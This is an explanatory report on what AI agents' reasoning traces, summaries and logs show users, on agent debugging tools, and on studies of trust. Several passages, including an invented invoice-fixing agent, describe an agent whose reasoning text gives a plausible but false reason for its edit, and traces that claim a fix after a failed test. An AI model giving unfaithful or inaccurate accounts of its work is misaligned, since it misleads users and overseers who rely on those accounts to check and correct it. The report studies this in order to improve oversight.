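# Showing Users an AI Agent's Intermediate Reasoning Steps: Debugging, Trust and Misleading Traces

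## The steps an agent produces and the ones users see

An AI agent is a program that gives a task to a language model and lets the model choose actions, such as opening a file or running a command, until the task is done. Along the way, the agent also produces reasoning text, plans, tool requests, tool output and progress messages. Product developers must decide how much of this to show users. These outputs can look similar on screen, even though they come from different sources and go wrong in different ways.

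### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file by itself, so ordinary software around it, which programmers call the harness, does that on its behalf. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), a news report on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes the harness as a loop that takes the user's input and has the model generate either a tool call or a reply. One pass goes like this:

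1. The harness sends the model its context: the user's instruction, a description of the available tools, and what has happened so far.
2. The model writes reasoning, in which it works out what to do next.
3. The model writes a tool call, a short structured request such as "read this file".
4. The harness executes the request and captures the result.
5. The harness adds the result to the context and goes back to the first step.

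The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool. That reply is the final report. An agent run is one attempt, from instruction to final report.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, includes a sample program in *Thinking Mode*, its documentation for programmers. In a short run of the program, a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. On the first pass, the model reasons that it needs the date, tells the user it will look that up, and calls a date tool, which returns 19 April 2026. On the second pass, it calls a weather tool for 20 April and gets back "Cloudy 7~13°C". On the third pass, it gives a forecast without calling a tool, so the program stops.

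Working agents run for much longer. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) collected 120 runs of three software-repair agents and wrote each run as a sequence of triples, each made up of a thought, an action and the action's result. The runs totaled 2,822 passes through the loop, an average of about 23.5 per run. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user. Few users will read all of that, so any display involves choosing which steps to show.

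### An invented example

In an invented example, a small firm's invoice totals differ from its ledger by one cent, and an employee asks a coding agent why. The agent makes six tool calls to read three files, search the code once, edit one file and run the tests. It then reports that it has fixed the problem.

The problem is in the rounding. On an invoice with three lines, each carrying 33.4 cents of tax, the total tax is $1.00 if the program adds the lines before rounding, but 99 cents if it rounds each line first. A programmer once left a comment in one of the three files recommending that the code round each line first, and the agent does this. In its reasoning text, the agent attributes the choice to an accounting convention and never mentions the comment.

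Because the case is invented, we can stipulate that the agent would have chosen a different rule without the comment, and that the ledger does round line by line, so the edit is right. Both facts would be hard to establish in real life.

### Five kinds of material

The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, describes the model typically restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail. A trace can misreport events. Bouzenia and Pradel give the example of a result that reads "Test failed" followed by the thought "The bug was fixed". A reader who sees both can catch the mismatch. A trace can also misstate the model's own reasons, as with the invoices, and then the reader has nothing obvious to check it against.

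A reasoning summary is a shorter text shown to users in place of the trace. At Anthropic, a second model writes it while the first is still working, and the first model never receives it. The summary repeats any errors in the trace and can also omit things. If the invoice agent's trace contained a paragraph of doubt about whether the convention applied, the summary might still read "Applied standard per-line rounding". Readers also can't tell from the style that a second model wrote the summary. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models includes a sample summary for a question about the capital of France. The answer is six words long, but the summary is more than seventy, written in the first person, about keeping the answer brief and perhaps adding a hint of Parisian charm.

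Progress notes are messages the agent addresses to the user during a run. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a model repairing a failing login test reports that it has "confirmed" that an expired token never gets refreshed and says which file it will edit. The finding may be wrong, and the edit may fail or never happen. Users can infer little from a gap between notes, since Claude models may skip them and write fewer in long chains of tool calls. The developer's software receives only a summary of each note, normally a sentence or two. OpenAI's interface labels intermediate "commentary" separately from the final answer, and OpenAI warns that software that loses the label can mistake commentary for the final answer. The invoice employee might then read "Found the cause, correcting it now" and think the job is finished before any test has run.

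The harness writes the action log, adding an entry as it executes each call. Each entry records the tool, the inputs, the result and any changed files. The log for the invoice run has six entries. A log can be wrong if the logging software is faulty, and it can be incomplete if a command starts another program whose effects the harness doesn't detect. It can also accurately record a wrong result from a tool. The weather tool in DeepSeek's sample program is a stand-in that returns the same words for every city and date. When the user then asks about Guangzhou, the model writes in its reasoning that the weather is the same as in Hangzhou and passes the forecast on. A log of that run would correctly record what the tool returned, but the forecast would still be worthless. Similarly, a "Tests passed" entry can be true, but the employee can't learn anything from it about her missing cent if none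 of the firm's tests involves an invoice with several lines.

An after-the-fact explanation is a justification that a model writes once the answer exists, often at the user's request. It need not come from the model that answered. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had DeepSeek R1 answer science problems and DeepSeek V3 argue for each answer. Because V3 had not produced the answers, its text could be a good argument for them but hardly a record of how R1 reached them.

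Asking the original model is a smaller improvement than one might expect. DeepSeek's interface ignores the reasoning from a turn in later turns if that turn involved no tool call. OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 leave out reasoning from earlier turns by default. When a user asks such a model "why did you say that?", it constructs a reason from the conversation and its own answer, without access to its earlier reasoning text.

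### Recorded and generated

Software records the action log, while a model generates the trace, the summary, the progress notes and the after-the-fact explanation. The answers to most questions about what to show users depend on this difference.

If the harness works, the employee can use the log to check whether the agent really ran the tests, but not why it rounds line by line. The log shows that the agent opened the file containing the comment before it made the edit, so the comment could be the reason, but the agent opened two other files as well. The reasoning trace includes an explanation, but it is only the model's own account.

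Logs and traces sometimes overlap. The model writes the inputs to its tool calls, so logs contain generated text. If the agent writes "all totals verified" into a file, the log proves only that it wrote those words. Traces can also be stored in log files; Bouzenia and Pradel took the thoughts they studied from the agents' logs. Storing a trace this way guarantees that the reader sees what the model wrote, but not that it is true.

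### What products show in late 2026

Providers document what they return through an API, the interface that other companies use to build their products. A product can show its users at most what the API returns.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold the raw trace. Anthropic says it does so to prevent misuse. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the interface returns only the final output unless the programmer asks for "thought summaries", and the underlying reasoning is sent in encrypted form. DeepSeek returns the full text in a separate field from the answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, has the raw text. According to LightLLM's *Reasoning Parser*, the manual for one program that serves such models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 write their reasoning between a pair of markers, and the program then separates it from the answer.

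| Provider | Raw trace available? | What arrives by default | What the programmer can ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | No reasoning text on newer models; a summary on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | A summary, or on some models progress notes alone (in beta) |
| OpenAI | No | No summary | A summary, on models that support it |
| Google | No | Final output only | A summary |
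| DeepSeek | Yes | The full trace | Reasoning switched off |
| Open-weight models, as served by LightLLM | Yes | Depends on the operator | Depends on the operator |

Claude has returned less of its reasoning over time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models returned summaries, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* from AWS, the Amazon cloud service that also sells access to Claude. Since Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic has returned no reasoning text by default. A programmer who requests summaries from a model that also writes progress notes gets both in the same format, with nothing to tell them apart. Anthropic has added a setting, still in beta, that lets interfaces show the notes while hiding the reasoning.

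On-screen labels can blur these differences. Google Cloud's *Thinking* says that users of Agent Studio, a workbench for building with Gemini, can view the "full thinking process", but later describes the same panel as holding summaries. The summaries are available for Gemini 2.5 and newer models, and Google Cloud now lists Gemini 4 Argon among its models with adjustable thinking. Someone judging a product should therefore ask which text its "thinking" panel contains.

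An empty panel is ambiguous too. Google returns no summary when a request is too simple to need much reasoning, and some kinds of reasoning, such as images, may have none. Software faults can also leave the panel empty. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a respondent reproduced a fault in which several GPT-5 models returned blank summaries. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge for the full reasoning whether or not anyone sees it. OpenAI and Google also report how many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) the reasoning used, and a product could show that number without showing any of the text.

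### Faithful, convincing and correct

A trace is faithful if it reports the factors that caused the answer. The invoice agent would have picked another rule if the comment had been missing, so a trace that leaves out the comment is unfaithful. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, distinguish the trace from the form in which users see it. They do not treat even the trace as a faithful record of the model's internal computation, and they ask only whether the displayed form helps people check the output.

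The invoice trace is nonetheless convincing. Rounding line by line is a real practice, the explanation fits the edit, and an accountant might well accept it. The answer is also correct, since the edit matches the ledger. The trace is still unfaithful, because faithfulness depends on what led the agent to make the edit. A model that has learned from a great deal of writing about accounting can give a sound reason for a rule regardless of why it chose that rule.

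A right answer with a sound reason is good enough for this invoice, but the next repository could contain an old comment that gives the wrong rule for that firm. The agent may follow that comment and again cite a convention as its reason. An employee who concluded from the first run that the agent knows the firm's accounting would be mistaken. A trace showing that the agent was following a comment would have been less impressive but more useful, especially when the comment was bad.

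A user has calibrated trust when she accepts the AI's correct answers and rejects its wrong ones. Palod and colleagues call this appropriate trust. Lim and colleagues judge trust slightly differently, by whether it matches the evidence the display shows. The difference matters when the display misleads, because a user can respond sensibly to everything on the screen and still accept a wrong answer.

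Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a user accepts as correct. If the employee accepts twenty of the agent's fixes and five are faulty, her false trust is 25 per cent. The measure excludes good fixes that she rejected. It also depends heavily on how accurate the agent is. Palod and colleagues point out that users of a nearly perfect model will show little false trust even if they accept everything without reading it.

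### Two hopes for showing steps

Some hope that visible steps will make faults easier to find. OpenAI's API reference, as quoted in the forum thread, describes reasoning summaries as useful for debugging. Google advises developers who get an unexpected response to study the thought summaries to see how the model "arrived at its conclusion", and to correct it from there. This advice assumes that the summary is reasonably faithful. In the invoice example, the comment misled the agent, but the summary gave an accounting convention as the reason. A developer who followed the advice might add an instruction about conventions and would leave the comment in the file for the next run. The action log would at least have shown her which three files the agent read.

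The other hope is that seeing the steps will help users trust right answers and doubt wrong ones. This matters most for people who cannot check the result themselves, such as an employee who does not read code. The steps help her only if she can tell the reasoning behind a wrong fix from the reasoning behind a right one. If the agent writes equally fluent reasoning in both cases, showing it may just lead her to accept more fixes, right or wrong.

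## Finding faults from an agent's recorded steps

Debugging an agent means working back from a bad result to its cause. A programmer can usually reproduce an ordinary bug by running the same program on the same input, but an agent's model chooses its words partly at random, so the same instruction can lead to a different run each time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) compares this to "flaky" tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next without any change to the program. Agents can also fail without an error message, and a wrong decision at step 7 may not become visible until step 50.

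### The procedure, applied to an invoice

A developer can take the problem in this order:

1. Reproduce the failure.
2. Find the first step that went wrong.
3. Decide whether the fault lies in the prompt, the model, a tool or the surrounding program.
4. Change one thing.
5. Rerun the agent from that point.

Suppose a second firm uses the invoice agent, which got its first job right. The firm's old code rounds the tax on each line up to the next cent, so an invoice with three lines taxed at 33.4 cents each carries $1.02 of tax. The firm's ledger adds the lines before rounding and has $1.00. An outdated comment in the code recommends rounding each line to the nearest cent. The agent reads three files, including an export from the ledger and the file with the comment. It then searches the code, makes one edit and runs the tests, and again cites an accounting convention to explain its choice.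 The tests pass because none of them uses an invoice with several lines. The tax now comes to 99 cents, and an employee asks a developer to find out why.

The developer restores the code to its original state and runs the agent ten times with the same model, settings and instruction. If eight runs end at 99 cents and two at $1.00, she knows that the failure was not a one-off. If it had never recurred, she would have had only the record of the original run, which is a good reason to store the model's inputs and the tools' results in full.

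To find the first wrong step, she needs to know what counts as wrong. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied a usable definition to 2,518 agent runs. A step is an error if it commits the agent to something, is wrong on the evidence available at that moment, and leads away from any path that could still solve the task. Reading the comment was not an error, because reading doesn't commit the agent to anything, but the edit was, because the agent had already opened the ledger export containing the $1.00 figure.

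Starting from the first error matters because errors spread. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most followed from an earlier error in reasoning or planning. A developer who starts with the most conspicuous error message will often fix only a symptom. The first error can also occur long before the run ends. Across the sets of runs in *LongRCA Bench* (2026), the median distance from the root error to the end of the run ranged from 24 to 186 steps. Bouzenia and Pradel found patterns that can help a reader skim, including two typical of failing runs: repeating an identical action without following it up, and writing one fix after another without running tests in between.

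Next, the developer checks exactly what the model received before it made the edit. If the file reader cut off the ledger export above the tax figure, the fault is in a tool. If the harness dropped the export from the context to save space, the fault is in the surrounding program. If the export and the comment are both there, complete and legible, then the model gave the comment more weight than the ledger, and the prompt had no instruction to follow the ledger when the two conflict. She could reasonably blame either the model or the prompt, but she can fix only the prompt.

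Before repairing anything, she wants to know whether the comment caused the error. Deleting it from the file won't test this if she resumes the run just before the edit, because the agent has already read the file and has the comment in its context. She has to resume from before the agent opened the file, or remove the comment from the recorded tool result. She should change nothing else. If she also adds an instruction to match the ledger and the total comes out correct, she won't know which change fixed it.

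### Why a rerun is better evidence than reading

As at the first firm, the log can show that the agent read the comment before making the edit, but not that the comment caused the edit, because the log covers only what happened with the comment in place. The developer can test this by rerunning the agent without the comment and checking whether it still makes the edit. This works even when the reasoning text leaves out the real influence, as it does here, because she can judge by the agent's edit and ignore its explanation.

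Random variation between runs weakens this evidence. Two of the ten original runs ended at $1.00 with the comment in place. If the comment made no difference, a single rerun without it would have about a one in five chance of ending at $1.00, and the developer would wrongly think she had found the cause. She needs to rerun the agent several times from the same point, both with and without the comment. Suppose eight out of ten runs with the comment end at 99 cents, and only one out of ten without it does. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than once in a hundred such experiments.

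If a second file recommends the same rounding rule, removing the comment may change nothing, even though the comment alone would have been enough to cause the error. A successful repair may not identify the cause either, because an instruction to add the lines before rounding would probably produce $1.00 whether the error came from the comment, the model's habits or a truncated file.

Reruns also require the developer to restore everything to its earlier state, which is sometimes impossible. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has sent an email, since restoring the agent's own state does not unsend it.

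### AgentStepper

*AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a debugger for people who build coding agents. It shows a run as two parallel chats, one between the harness and the model and the other between the harness and the tools. A language model summarizes each event in one sentence, and the developer can open the full text behind it. The debugger saves the state of the code after every tool call, so the developer can see what the call changed. She can also pause the run at a breakpoint before or after any call to the model or a tool, then edit the prompt, the model's reply, the request to the tool or the tool's output. In the invoice case, she could delete the comment from the file reader's output and let the agent continue. Hutter and Pradel connected the debugger to three existing agents by changing 39 to 42 lines of code in each.

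Twelve people took part in the test of AgentStepper, half computer science students and half doctoral candidates. Six used AgentStepper. The other six got the agents' console output and detailed log files, which they all chose to read in an ordinary code editor. Participants first had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which an agent kept repeating the same edit until the run ended. The questions ranged from the agent's overall goal to which software packages it had installed. Participants then examined two more runs, each of which had failed because of a bug in the agent's harness, and had 12 minutes per run to identify the bug.

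The AgentStepper debugger made little difference to comprehension. The median score was 64 per cent with the logs and 67 per cent with AgentStepper, and scores varied widely in both groups. But participants found the bug in 2 of 12 attempts (17 per cent) with the logs, compared with 6 of 10 (60 per cent) with AgentStepper, after Hutter and Pradel excluded one person who already knew the agents. Average frustration was 5.4 out of 7 with the logs and 2.4 with AgentStepper.

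Hutter and Pradel describe the difference in finding bugs as statistically significant, but the samples are small. On each task, one of six people succeeded in one group and three of five in the other. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for either task alone. Pooling the tasks makes the result look stronger, but it counts each person twice. The participants also hadn't built the agents they were debugging, and Hutter and Pradel acknowledge that the tasks may not resemble real debugging. Participants apparently had no live agent to pause or edit, because the debugger was loaded with finished runs. The study therefore tested the display and provides little evidence on whether stepping and live editing help.

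One of the bugs suggests why the display helped. A tool reported success, but a fault in the harness had kept the change from reaching the code. Participants using AgentStepper could compare the success message with the saved state of the code and see that nothing had changed. This is a reason to show file changes in particular. More reasoning text would not have helped much, because the model had received the same false message.

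### AGDebugger

Epperson and colleagues first interviewed five Microsoft developers who build teams of agents. The developers complained that they had to read long text files after each run and restart from the beginning to test any change. In response, the researchers built AGDebugger, which saves each agent's state before every message. A user can go back to any message and continue from there, with or without editing it, and the tool keeps the old version of the conversation next to the new one. Continuing without an edit provides the comparison run that the invoice developer needs. The restored state is only approximate. For example, a browsing agent returns to the same page and scroll position, but not to the exact state of the programs running on the page.

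The study used two failed runs by a team of five agents, one 71 messages long and the other 90. In the first part, six participants had 15 minutes to find the errors in each run. They used AGDebugger for one run and a reduced version, without resets or the visual overview, for the other. Epperson and colleagues judged the error descriptions equally good with both versions. Participants spent about 10 of the 15 minutes reading before trying any edit. Five of the six still preferred the full version, mainly because they could edit and reset messages.

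In the second part, eight new participants received a list of the errors already found and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the correct answer. Only two got the exact answer. Both had edited messages near the beginning of the conversation. Later edits often had no obvious effect, possibly because the model still had all the earlier messages in its context. Participants were often unsure whether an edit had worked. Some also gave the browsing agent several tasks in one message, which seemed reasonable, but the agent could handle only one at a time. Participants liked being able to experiment and rated the reset feature 4.9 out of 5, even though most of them failed at the task.

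One of the two successful participants told the agents to sort a table before reading from it. This worked, which supports the idea that the agents had misread the unsorted table. The other participant suggested using code instead of searching the web. That produced the right answer without using the table, so it tells us little about what went wrong there.

### Long runs, and a comparison these studies lack

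Someone supervising several agents for hours has to find things quickly without reading everything. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) offers four views of the same run: a feed that separates reasoning from tool requests and results, a timeline of where the agent spent its time, a technical log of each call to the model, and a plain record of the commands. The user can also interrupt an agent with a message, or have a second model check the agent's work against the task.

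In the AgentGUI study, eight participants looked up facts about agent runs, such as which files an agent had produced. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the standard dashboard for the same agent. Accuracy was 93 per cent with AgentGUI and 80 per cent with the dashboard, though the dashboard's average would have been about 84 per cent without one score of 50 per cent. The questions came with guidance on where to look, so the study measured how fast people can retrieve information, not whether they can tell that something has gone wrong.

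All three studies showed the steps to every participant. Hutter and Pradel compared their debugger with logs, Epperson and colleagues compared theirs with a simpler viewer of the same messages, and Zhao and colleagues made sure that both interfaces contained the same kinds of information. A company can use the results to choose between a good viewer and a text file, but not to decide whether to show steps at all, because none of the studies measured how much worse people would do with only the final report and the changed files.

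A study of that question would have to give some participants the steps and others only the result, and count how many in each group identify the true cause. Most of AgentStepper's comprehension questions would be useless for this, because nobody can say which packages an agent installed without some record of the run. The bug-finding tasks would work better. For faults like the edit that never reached the code, probably nobody could find the cause from the agent's failure alone. In the invoice example, the developer could find the wrong rounding rule in the changed file, and the steps would mainly help her explain why the agent chose it.

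### Errors inside long reasoning text

A single reasoning trace can run to more than a hundred sentences, and an error can be in any of them. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who tried to find and explain the errors in a trace. Some began with the plan, others went to the key assumptions, and one looked for repetition as a sign of difficulty. They complained about length and repetition, and several could not connect conclusions to their premises once the model had started correcting itself. To check a claim, they searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

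Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag for such users. It splits a trace into sentences, picks out those that contain a checkable claim, and links each one to the earlier sentences it depends on. It then looks up factual claims on the web and translates the logical steps into formulas for a program that checks whether the conclusion follows. The display marks suspected errors in red and draws lines to the later sentences that depend on them.

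On 13 traces labelled by hand, ReasonDiag caught on average 80 per cent of the errors, but only 31 per cent of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple yes-or-no prompt caught fewer errors (66 per cent), but 43 per cent of its flags were correct. Chen and colleagues accept the false alarms because a missed error may force the user to search the whole trace again. Many false alarms occur in clusters because, after one early misjudgment, the system also flags the sentences that build on it. Sixteen people then tried ReasonDiag and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. The study had no comparison group, so these ratings cannot establish that people find more errors with ReasonDiag than by reading the plain text.

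One participant used the tool to examine DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about how many times a certain baseball player batted in 1977, a question Epperson and colleagues also used. The model produced some figures from memory with the remark "but I'm not sure", and some steps later its reasoning presented them as established. Following the lines between sentences helped the participant see that no new evidence had appeared between those steps.

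ReasonDiag checks whether the text of a trace is true and consistent, but not whether it faithfully reflects the agent's reasoning. A web search would support the invoice agent's appeal to an accounting convention, so ReasonDiag would not mark anything in that trace red.

### Having a model find the error

Since people spend most of their time reading, a model that could read the run and point to the error would help. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 148 agent runs in which annotators marked 841 errors. In these runs, agents research questions on the web (the GAIA tasks) or repair software (SWE-bench). The errors fall into three broad groups: reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution. To score, a model must identify both the location and the type of an error. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 per cent overall.

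In May 2026, Madvil, Dym and colleagues tested newer models in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. The table gives the share of reported errors that matched a marked error in both place and type.

| Model and method | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the whole run | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, reading the whole run | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading the whole run | 10.6% | 0% |
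| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the whole run | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4, checking steps separately | 61.6% | 63.8% |

The newer models did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro when they read the whole run at once, and some runs were too long for them to read. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 per cent this way, but 63.8 per cent when software gave it one step at a time, along with some checks on the run as a whole. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, the company behind this method, and their measure does not penalise a model for errors it fails to report. Still, both scores came from the same model, so the way it receives the run clearly matters a great deal.

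TRAIL's labels are imperfect. Madvil and colleagues found a run in which an agent repeatedly called a tool with malformed inputs. The annotators blamed the tool's step for some calls and the model's step for others, although the cause was the same each time. A model tested on TRAIL can therefore lose points for a sensible answer. The inconsistency also shows how hard the third step of the debugging procedure can be, even for experts.

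Rahman and colleagues instead asked models to find only the first mistake in a run, which two annotators had marked independently, agreeing fairly well. The best of six models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, found it in 26.8 per cent of software runs and 32.3 per cent of computer-use runs. A much smaller model that Rahman's team trained for this task did better than all six. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), GPT-4o, an older general model, never identified the exact faulty step in TRAIL's runs, while always picking the middle step was right in 10 per cent of the research runs and 3 per cent of the software runs.

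Even an approximate location for an error can save a developer a lot of reading. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) describes a method that identifies a step no more than five away from the critical error in 72.8 per cent of runs. In a run of 250 steps, a developer could start with the suggested step and the five on either side, though in more than a quarter of cases the error will be elsewhere.

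## Whether visible reasoning helps users judge an answer

The employee with the invoice problem has to decide whether to accept the agent's fix. An experiment can test whether visible reasoning helps people like her choose or only makes them easier to convince, but it has to record their responses to right and wrong answers separately and include a comparison group that sees no reasoning.

Researchers have done such experiments with exam problems and moral questions, but not with long agent runs. The results are less clear than summaries of them suggest.

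### Accepting right answers and wrong ones

Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates online because they wanted participants who could follow a solution but not produce one. They gave each participant eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

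Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace, which GPT-4o-mini had written in under 250 words. The other two groups saw arguments that DeepSeek V3 had written after the fact. One of these groups saw only arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments both for and against it.

Palod and colleagues report each group's precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that the group accepted). Because half of the answers were right, the share of wrong answers that each group accepted equals recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. For the full trace, that is 76.0 × 42.1 ÷ 57.9, or about 55 per cent. The table gives this share for each group.

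| What the group saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

People who guess accept right and wrong answers equally often, so the difference between the two acceptance rates would be zero. The answer-only group's difference was fairly close to zero. Compared with that group, people who saw the full trace had an acceptance rate 15 percentage points higher for right answers and only 2 points higher for wrong ones.

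That is hard to reconcile with the abstract, in which Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" and conclude that users accept more answers regardless of whether they are correct. Another table in the paper gives slightly different acceptance rates. In that table, users accepted 75 per cent of correct answers with the trace and 60 per cent with the answer alone, and they accepted 54 per cent of wrong answers in both cases. Palod and colleagues also write in their introduction that traces significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their results false trust was 41.9 per cent with the trace and 47.3 per cent with the answer alone, the highest of the five groups.

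The description fits the one-sided arguments somewhat better, since they produced the highest acceptance of wrong answers. But even with those arguments, acceptance of right answers rose more than acceptance of wrong ones.

Participants who saw the full trace and those who saw arguments for and against the answer both made the correct decision about 60 per cent of the time. The trace group accepted almost 65 per cent of all answers, while the group that saw both sides accepted 57 per cent. The answer-only group also accepted 57 per cent, but fewer of the answers it accepted were correct. A company mainly worried about users accepting wrong answers therefore has a reason to prefer arguments on both sides, but these results aren't evidence that traces carry no information.

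### What the sample can support

These differences could easily be due to chance, because each group made only about 200 decisions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy is 54 to 67 per cent with the trace and 46 to 60 per cent with the answer alone. A simple test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.14, which understates the uncertainty because the test treats eight decisions by the same person as independent.

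Palod and colleagues ran more careful tests that allow for differences between people and problems, but these compared every other condition only with the arguments for and against. Showing the trace instead of those arguments made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.93) or to acceptance of wrong answers (p = 0.14). The tests did not compare the trace with the answer alone, which is the comparison that matters most to someone deciding whether to show a trace.

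Two differences in how well people judged the answers did meet the usual 0.05 threshold. People judged more accurately with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and they accepted more wrong answers with one-sided arguments than with two-sided ones (p = 0.017). But each result comes from a set of four comparisons, and neither would pass a strict correction for four tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0125. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that traces help or that they merely persuade, though if anything the figures suggest a modest benefit.

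The results also varied with what participants already knew. Before seeing the AI's answer, they said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows how often they then judged the AI's answer correctly.

| What the group saw | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
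| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the solution did best with the answer alone. They could compare it with their own, and more text could only distract them or lead them to abandon a correct judgment. But the percentages in this column apparently come from few decisions, since 61.5 and 76.9 per cent correspond to 8 and 10 out of 13, or multiples of these. Unlike the other participants, this group also had to enter their own answer before they saw the AI's.

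The employee with the invoice belongs in the last column. In that column, the full trace gave the highest accuracy and the lowest false trust (43.9 per cent, against 45.9 for the two-sided arguments and 54.3 for the answer alone). Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided arguments for users who are not confident that they can solve the problem, but their figures support this only for people who might have solved it with more time. For people who could not have solved it even then, the trace did at least as well. When these people saw only the answer, they could only guess whether it was right, so even a weak clue in the text could help.

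Other work does report the pattern that Palod and colleagues describe in their abstract. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied people answering general-knowledge questions with a language model's help. According to Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. The two results may differ because an explanation of a general-knowledge answer contains fewer clues than a worked solution to a physics problem, where a reader with some schooling can notice a step that looks odd, but nobody has tested this directly.

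### More trust without better results

In everyday use, people judge an AI's answer, use it in their own work and form an impression of how well they did. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Explaining Too Much?* with 559 adults in the United States. Each participant solved ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with an AI chat window beside the questions. The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right exactly half the time. Participants had to consult the AI at least once per problem but chose the final answer themselves. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had solved.

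| Average result | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

The people who saw full traces overestimated themselves the most, because they solved fewer problems than the answer-only group but gave practically the same estimate of their own performance.

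Participants in all three groups had little sense of which answers they had got right. They rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each problem, and on average it was only 5 to 7 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, with no reliable difference between the groups. Participants who estimated that they had a high total score were barely more likely to have one.

The lower score cannot be attributed to the trace alone, because the full-trace group differed from the others in two other ways. The other groups used GPT-5, which does not reveal its raw trace, so Fernandes and colleagues gave the full-trace group gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model whose reasoning anyone can read. Both models scored five out of ten on the chosen problems, but participants could ask unlimited follow-up questions, and the models were not matched on how well they answered those. Someone who challenged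 a wrong answer may well have received better help from GPT-5.

The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the AI's answer after reading the trace, while the summary group saw the summary and answer together. The researchers intended the delay to make people think for themselves first. They argue that this should have helped the full-trace group, so traces could be more harmful than the study shows. That is possible, but the button could also have lowered scores. A participant who grew tired of a long trace might have moved on without looking at the answer, or might have accepted a tentative conclusion that the model later abandoned.

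Comparing the summary with the answer alone is much fairer, since both groups used GPT-5. Summaries made almost no difference to the number of problems solved, but they raised trust by about a fifth of a point on the five-point scale, and participants found the interaction more interesting and exciting. The AI was wrong half the time in both groups, so its performance didn't justify the extra trust. The groups still differed in one small way, because participants who saw summaries also had to rate the reasoning after every problem, which may have affected how they thought about it.

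Extra trust is a problem mainly if people already trust these systems too much. They often do, according to research announced by UC Irvine (2025). Mark Steyvers, the cognitive scientist who led the work, describes a "calibration gap" between what language models know and what people think they know, and a "discrimination gap", which concerns how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones. The summaries in the LSAT experiment seem to have made the calibration gap slightly worse without improving the discrimination gap. Steyvers's team still thinks that models can learn to give explanations that let users gauge how uncertain an answer is. If so, what an explanation conveys about uncertainty may matter more than whether users get one.

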